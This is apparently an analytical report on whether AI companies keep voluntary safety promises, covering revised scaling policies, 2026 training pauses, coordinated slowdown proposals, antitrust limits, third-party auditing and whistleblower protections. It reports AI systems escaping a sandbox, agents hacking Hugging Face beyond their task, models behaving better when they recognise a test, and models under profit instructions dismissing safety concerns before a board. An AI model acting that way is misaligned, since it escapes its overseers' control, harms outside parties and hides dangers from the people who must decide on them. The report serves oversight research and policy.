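A company can rank first on safety and still do things that many people would object to. Krishan points to a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. The index's reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements". Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic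 kept its promise, but a compliance score can't measure whether the promise was good enough.

### Rewriting the rules

If companies revise their frameworks as they learn, we'd expect some rules to tighten and others to loosen, with no connection to release dates. Zhu compared successive versions and found that changes to existing commitments loosened them more often than they tightened them, but didn't compare those changes with the companies' test results. Three well-known revisions provide some of the missing evidence.

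| Policy | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on security | Before May 2025: the stricter "ASL-3" level must protect the weights against most insiders | May 2025: it need not protect them against staff who have access to systems that process the weights |
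| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on pausing | September 2023: pause if capabilities outrun the safety measures they require | February 2026: publish safety goals and report progress on them |

OpenAI's clause about rivals has a reasonable rationale, since holding back its own model does little for the public if another developer has already released an equally dangerous one without protection. OpenAI also said it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions rule out a secret race to the bottom but not a slow, public one, because the least careful developer in the world now influences what OpenAI requires of itself. If a rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could use filters that stop 70% and still be more protective, even if its original standard was 99%.

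Anthropic's security change is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule just before it applied. Anthropic made the change about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained at the time that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it. But Anthropic did put the rest of the ASL-3 protections in place, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The policy seems to have made the release safer than it would otherwise have been, though less safe than Anthropic had first promised.

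The February 2026 revision went much further. Semafor describes the old policy as requiring Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. The new version allows more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [itself] to the mast". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

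Critics mostly accept Kaplan's reasoning but object to its consequences. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* grants that a pause by one company may not make the world safer if the others race ahead, and that Anthropic made the change openly. But it criticizes Anthropic for replacing a limit that could have stopped a release with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" that the company grades itself. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues more generally that a hard stop becomes negotiable once the company that controls it starts to worry about rivals.

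Companies usually said they would delay a model if they couldn't put the protections in place in time, and most readers would not have guessed that there was an unwritten exception for when competitors didn't do the same. One defense is that such commitments were never meant to work alone. The companies were drafting rules for governments to copy, the argument goes, and everyone sensible expected an exception in case rivals refused to join. Perhaps some people inside the companies did think so.

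Anthropic's reason for the change matters more here than the change itself. Kaplan's explanation is that the company would have lost too much by stopping alone, and under the structural view, this is how modest reforms fail. The revision would look like learning if Anthropic had said instead that the threshold was in the wrong place, or that its tests couldn't detect what the policy assumed they could. Some of the revision may have been learning. A reformer can fairly reply that Kaplan's explanation discredits only unconditional promises by a single company, and that a rule covering every company would not have the same weakness.

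### Holding back without a rule

Nine months after it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. More than three years after the White House pledges, one of the few companies to score above zero on guarding its weights evidently thought its security still needed improvement.

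The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of some finished models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough, and it restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly".

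The six-week delay could cost Anthropic about $2.7bn in revenue in a quarter like the last one, when it took in $17bn. This estimate assumes that all of the company's revenue growth depends on new models and that the delay pushes every later model back by six weeks. Revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, or about 19% every six weeks, so revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The real loss is probably smaller, because sales also grow for other reasons and the idle chips can serve customers. Still, this is a lot of money to give up for something the company could have skipped.

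Amodei instead considers how far a company would fall behind its competitors. He wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI also stopped, and did so earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test models. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* adds that OpenAI also cited an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later described a pause in September, "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI stopped once or twice.

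These pauses are better evidence for the reform view than any published policy, because the companies gave something up. But they are not quite evidence that companies keep promises. Anthropic describes its delay as a decision by its leaders, who remain free to decide differently next time. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing as normal would have been hard to defend.

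Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for what would have happened otherwise. Only Anthropic knows whether it was ready to start training in November. A shortage of chips or an unfinished dataset could have caused some of the same delay, and a company looks better if it attributes a delay to caution. This doubt is easier to resolve than most, because Anthropic now has outside evaluators inside the company who could check the schedule and report on it.

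Some delays that look like voluntary restraint came at the government's request or direction, so they shouldn't count in the companies' favor. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities.

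Amodei claims more generally that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission at many points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. That seems a fair summary of the evidence so far.

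### Slowing down together

A company that won't stop alone might stop if its rivals did. The companies talked about this increasingly during 2026, at first without agreeing on who should act. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but it didn't offer to go first. It argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic admitted that this would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

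The employees were more united than their employers. On 28 July, an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories from the companies. Asking for tools that would make a slowdown possible is more modest than asking their employers to stop.

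By 11 September, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) doubted that they would agree. The next day, Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective, hacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

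In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He said that pacing did not mean halting training.

His plan had three steps, and only the first bound Anthropic. The table adds the main proposals that followed in November.

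| Step | Who has committed to it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No |
| Common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies | Nobody alone | Yes, on rivals and partly on governments |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nobody alone | Yes, on governments |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment | No |
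| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | Nobody yet; OpenAI proposed it | Yes, on rivals |

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised within about a day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right," and Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Neither Musk's post nor general support from Google is a commitment that anybody could check. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators from METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the consulting firm Accenture. The White House Accord had recommended similar access across the industry.

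Amodei would call Altman's quick response a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. A voluntary promise could plausibly spread this way without enforcement, and the evaluators are a good example.

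Competition on safety works less well for promises that would slow a company down. OpenAI could match the evaluators without training its models any more slowly. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic leads, it has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but also makes them hurry. He adds that even the best safety practices in the industry still fall far short. He also suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice because they want the job, which may give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

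OpenAI's November proposal shows how far the companies still are from a common promise. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each correct next word or word fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. The measure is convenient, but later training can make a model much better at acting in the world while hardly changing how well it predicts text.

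Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has explained to employees three proposals the industry has discussed, and expects it to be difficult to get all the developers to agree.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law may stop AI companies from agreeing on safety measures even when they want to. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint decision to release better models more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, which governments would need to permit but not join. Constantin notes that Europe has no equivalent to offer. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions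 in 2004, and its only comparable guidance for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to advise against another joint statement.

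If AI companies agree to slow down together, their good intentions may not help them much in court. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap engineering was unsafe. The Court held that Congress had decided in favor of competition and that only Congress could make an exception. Antitrust law mainly considers how an agreement affects customers, and the people who would gain most from a slowdown may be bystanders rather than customers.

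There is also a good case against an exemption. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models might also discuss prices, or set standards that only they can afford to meet. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already allows. Relying on guidance seems sensible for sharing safety research or agreeing on how to test a model, but it might not be enough for an agreement to delay training, which would cost the companies most.

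Antitrust law is only a partial excuse, however, because it has never stopped a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did this year, or from asking for a law that would also bind its rivals.

### Has AI progress slowed?

There is no sign yet that AI companies keep safety promises that no one can enforce. In November, two months after Amodei's first essay, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mentions the proof alongside a run of AI-assisted hacks and finds it comical that the head of OpenAI complains about the speed of AI.

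But it's too early to conclude the promises have failed. Developers take months to turn a training run into a product, so late-2026 results mostly reflect decisions from before the calls to slow down. Anthropic's delay affects a model it hasn't begun to pretrain. If the delay makes a difference, outsiders should see it in 2027 releases.

Even then, a single six-week delay sets progress back by six weeks without changing its speed. The 14-day wait is different because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. Suppose a company needs 26 weeks to go from one generation to the next. If the wait holds up the whole process, the company needs 28 weeks and progresses about 7% more slowly. If AI cut the cycle to, say, four weeks, the same wait would slow progress by a third. So the rule would have little effect now and a large one if AI began to improve itself very quickly, which is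 when Amodei wants a speed limit. That is also when the rule would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals had no such rule.

Anthropic will soon face another test of its restraint. Amodei has said the company could delay pretraining again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic has not published the standard it will use to decide, so unless the evaluators report on it, outsiders will know only whether training has started.

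## Can auditors and employees hold a company to its own rules?

A company that writes its own safety rules usually also judges whether it has followed them. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, the public will have to rely on someone with access to its records, such as an outside auditor or an employee willing to speak, to say whether its security was good enough. But an auditor needs the company's cooperation and is usually paid by it, and an employee who speaks risks losing salary and shares.

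### What an audit would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that are closer to an inspection of the whole company than a set of tests on a model. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry. They would cover misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how the company's own staff use a model, because it can do damage before it goes on sale.

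Different promises need different evidence.

| Promise | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| A safety team gets 20% of the computing power | Records of how the company allocates its chips |
| Staff test every model before their colleagues use it | Dated test results and logs of internal use |
| Only forty people can copy the model's weights | Access logs, and permission to try to break in |
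| The head of safety can delay a release | Records of past decisions and private interviews with staff |

The promise about computing power resembles one OpenAI made in 2023, and the other three are invented. Little of this evidence comes from testing the model, so an auditor could understand a model perfectly and still miss a broken promise about who can copy it.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. The next level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more private information and less trust in the company. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. A company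 that gets a favorable audit today may therefore have deceived the auditor.

An audit can also go out of date within days, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. Some of them work for organizations that assess or certify AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits, but they openly acknowledge how little today's audits can establish.

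### How much access is enough?

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes its limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions, settled in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

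Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Outsiders can use even ordinary access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities, and deeper access exposes more trade secrets. So it would help to know which kinds of access auditors don't need.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see into the model it was auditing, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, as a stand-in for computing power. They measured the auditors' performance on three tasks.

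| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | More queries and more computing power |
| Catch a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question | Seeing the model's internal calculations, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies by a language model | Seeing one layer of the internal calculations; further layers added little |

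They conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes bargain. A developer that won't give auditors inside access to its model could offer more queries or more computing power instead, which might be a good trade for a fairness audit. It would be a poor trade if the auditor suspects the developer of cheating, because inside access was decisive for catching manipulation. A developer that is cheating also has the most reason to refuse that access.

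The experiment's scale limits what we can conclude from it. The first two tasks used more than 3,000 tiny models that the researchers trained themselves. The lie-detection task used four real language models, none of them frontier models. When the auditor faced kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, more computing power helped, but more access didn't always.

### The client pays the auditor

Access is of little use if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds. In most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. It also lets the company ask several firms what they would examine and hire the one with the narrowest plan.

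Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $10m a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the client for five more years, unless it files a bad report. Hiding a problem is then worth $50m to the firm. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody re-checks the work and exposes the omission, the penalty has to exceed $250m before honesty pays. But if somebody else assigns the auditor, and the firm keeps its work whatever it reports, there is no $50m to protect and a small penalty is enough. (All these numbers are invented.)

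Auditors may favor a client without being corrupt. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite psychologists who argue that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. This is a worry about Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have desks and badges at the company. They see far more than an outsider would, but they work every day beside the people they are judging.

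### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best available test of what happens when the client no longer controls the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

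Everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

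- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

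Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research center behind the study. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a very low reading.

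Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), or by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks for the whole state, according to 3ie, a charity that supported the study. Software now picks the auditors so that neither the plants nor the officials can.

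Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they can't say how much each one achieved. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and re-checks do little if an auditor can still win clients by being lenient.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson from Gujarat about who picks the auditor should carry over best to AI, because it isn't specific to factories. Auditors there already had qualifications, a time limit with each client and the threat of losing their certificates, and they still filed false reports. Accrediting AI auditors and making them disclose conflicts of interest, as Brundage and colleagues propose, may therefore achieve little while developers choose and pay them. Their paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that this should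 come first.

Re-checking carries over less well to AI. Two engineers with the same equipment will get similar readings from a chimney. But two AI evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a second opinion wouldn't show which was wrong. Re-checking would work better for factual claims, such as who can copy the weights or whether a test took place before a release.

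Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. AI developers present a similar problem that unannounced visits don't solve, because some models can recognize a test and may behave better during it.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, but few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. A random draw might also send a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's defenses against hackers. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified teams for each part of the audit, which would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest one.

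The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator acted on the reports. It had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of the plants at some point in the year before the experiment. The plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2m of capital. No American official has a comparable routine power over AI developers, and one who had it might hesitate to use it on a company worth more than $1tn. 3ie also credits local conditions, including court supervision, citizen activism and wide agreement that the old audits weren't working. Honest audits might still embarrass an AI company into changing course, but the experiment didn't test the effect of embarrassment.

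### The White House Accord

The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent attempt so far to bring auditors into the AI industry. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

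Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. The people who train and release models monitor the models' abilities and alignment, including any tendency to hack other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

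This design is sensible, and banks use a similar one. The second layer would fill a gap, since many companies' safety frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Written reports to the board also create a record, so directors who have read an auditor's warning will find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident. Delaware's courts allow shareholders to sue directors who knowingly ignore such warnings.

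But a company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty under it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump calling it "morally binding" and predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they can't see what happens inside each other's companies. Those that have had similar accidents may also prefer not to expose a rival's. By the time of the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they shouldn't have.

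The original text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Due by | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
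| 31 December 2026 | Announced a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Tried to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The New Year's Eve deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that no date exists for finishing an audit. The companies haven't committed to publishing the results. Their commitment to the board meetings is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they only "will aim" to hold them by the end of January.

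The Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains in Fortune that the Accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example, in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), is an evaluator who accepts a narrow assignment, or who helped to design the controls under review, and then issues a favorable report. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

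Both have a commercial interest, since strict qualifications would bring work to established audit firms and keep cheaper competitors out. But the evidence from Gujarat independently supports the point about undercutting, because plants there bought audits for less than an honest one cost. It supports the auditors' proposed remedy less well, as the next table suggests.

| | Gujarat's reform | White House Accord |
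|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The company |
| Who re-checks the work? | Independent engineers | Nobody specified |
| Who acts on a bad report? | A regulator that can close the plant | The company's own board |

In the first three respects, the Accord resembles the system that Gujarat abandoned. It is weaker in the fourth, because even that system had a regulator with the power to punish. However, an AI company's auditor might worry more about its reputation than a little-known firm in Surat would, because people around the world would hear about a failure.

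We will learn little if the December deadline is met, because hiring an auditor is cheap, but much more if it is missed. The signatories conceded that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Illinois has already done so in part by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

### The government's own testers

A government laboratory could re-check the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A candidate in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently.

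The US center for AI safety has far less money than the companies it examines. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic took in $10m every 78 minutes in the third quarter. The center's director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been standing in since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

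Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. But their account fits with Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a story in The Information that the administration plans to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

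Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the center belongs to a department whose head the president appoints and so never had the legal independence of a central bank.

The end of publication seems the more serious loss. Outsiders can notice if a tester's published results suddenly become more lenient, but without publication they can't tell whether the White House has interfered. That interference could also hurt some companies, since an administration that has already punished Anthropic for refusing a military contract might want harsh findings about one developer and lenient ones about another.

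### Secrecy terms at OpenAI

Employees see what a company does every day, while auditors are there only some of the time. Employees can also tell auditors where to look, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to include staff interviews. This works only if employees are free to speak.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wouldn't sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

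Sam Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the terms. Altman's defense missed part of the problem, because a threat like this can silence people without being carried out. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

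Employees helped expose one broken promise at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May. He said the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the 20%.

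The disclosures embarrassed OpenAI but came too late to get the team its chips, because the company had already dissolved it. An auditor with access to the allocation records could have found the same problem months earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI, includes a company's allocation of computing power in its list of what auditors should see.

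### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them didn't involve breaking the law. For example, a researcher who thought a model was unsafe to release might have had nothing illegal to report.

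California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other rule. Developers can't use contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

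The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who finds something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. The new protection also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who goes straight to a newspaper, as several of the best-known critics did, can't count on it.

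Anthropic's staff gained another form of protection when the company went public. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to investors about safety controls. The law wouldn't help an employee whose company took a risk after telling investors the truth about it.

### When staff push for safety

Resigning is the most visible form of protest, but when a careful researcher leaves, the company becomes a little less careful unless the departure frightens its managers into changing something. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he continued to work on safety, but OpenAI lost his skills.

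Collective pressure from employees has sometimes worked. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But it fired dozens of workers in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, dropped the weapons promise in 2025, and signed its new Pentagon deal in 2026 despite internal objections.

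The 2018 protest at Google had an advantage because the contract was small, losing it barely affected the share price, and the company badly needed AI engineers, who could easily find other jobs. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, staff revolted against a board decision that threatened the value of everybody's shares.

We can estimate how strongly owning shares might influence an employee. Take an engineer with 50,000 Anthropic shares, worth $4.15m at the flotation price. Suppose a delay for safety tests would lower the share price by 10%, and the tests would cut the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company from 2% to 1%. The delay would cost the engineer $415,000, while the lower risk would be worth only 1% of $4.15m, or $41,500. An engineer who considered only the value of the shares would oppose the tests unless the delay lowered the share price by less than 1%.

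The engineer would also have to live through the disaster, and plenty of people would give up $415,000 to make one less likely. From the calculation, we should still expect staff to push for safety when the company would lose little by agreeing, or when a rule would bind its rivals too. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees fits this pattern, because it was about slowing the whole industry. The public would most need staff pressure when one company would have to fall behind alone, but that is also when staff are least likely to apply it.

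Employees may also lose bargaining power over time. If AI does more of the work of building AI, a company will have less to fear from employees' threats to resign.

### When a model decides what the board hears

AI may also filter employees' warnings to directors. A large company produces more incident reports than its directors can read, and a language model is an obvious tool for sorting them. *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the September 2026 experiment in which profit instructions made models more dismissive of borderline safety concerns, also measured how often the models recommended telling the board.

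*The Profit Alignment Problem* ran 3,600 trials in which eight models acted as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the official reporting threshold. The models recommended informing the board in 74.4% of trials without a profit instruction and 60.5% of trials with one. An instruction that explained the consequences of both false alarms and missed dangers raised the rate only to 66.0%.

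The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of trials, with or without the instruction. But the share of trials in which they used profit as a reason to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36% with the instruction. A board would find this problem hard to spot because its directors would receive fewer reports, not misleading ones.

None of the eight models is current, and their results varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more dismissive by over 15 percentage points, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. The effect is therefore not inevitable, and a company could test a model for it before using it to handle safety reports. An instruction to pursue safety alone caused no shift, so the simplest precaution is to keep profit out of the instructions for any model that does this work. An auditor could check those instructions in an afternoon.

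## Do disclosure laws and liability change what companies do?

An auditor or an employee can warn a company's directors, but the directors may do nothing. Two legal reforms, both still modest, can put more pressure on companies. Disclosure laws make them tell the government or the public what they are doing, and liability makes them pay for harm they have caused.

### What the laws require

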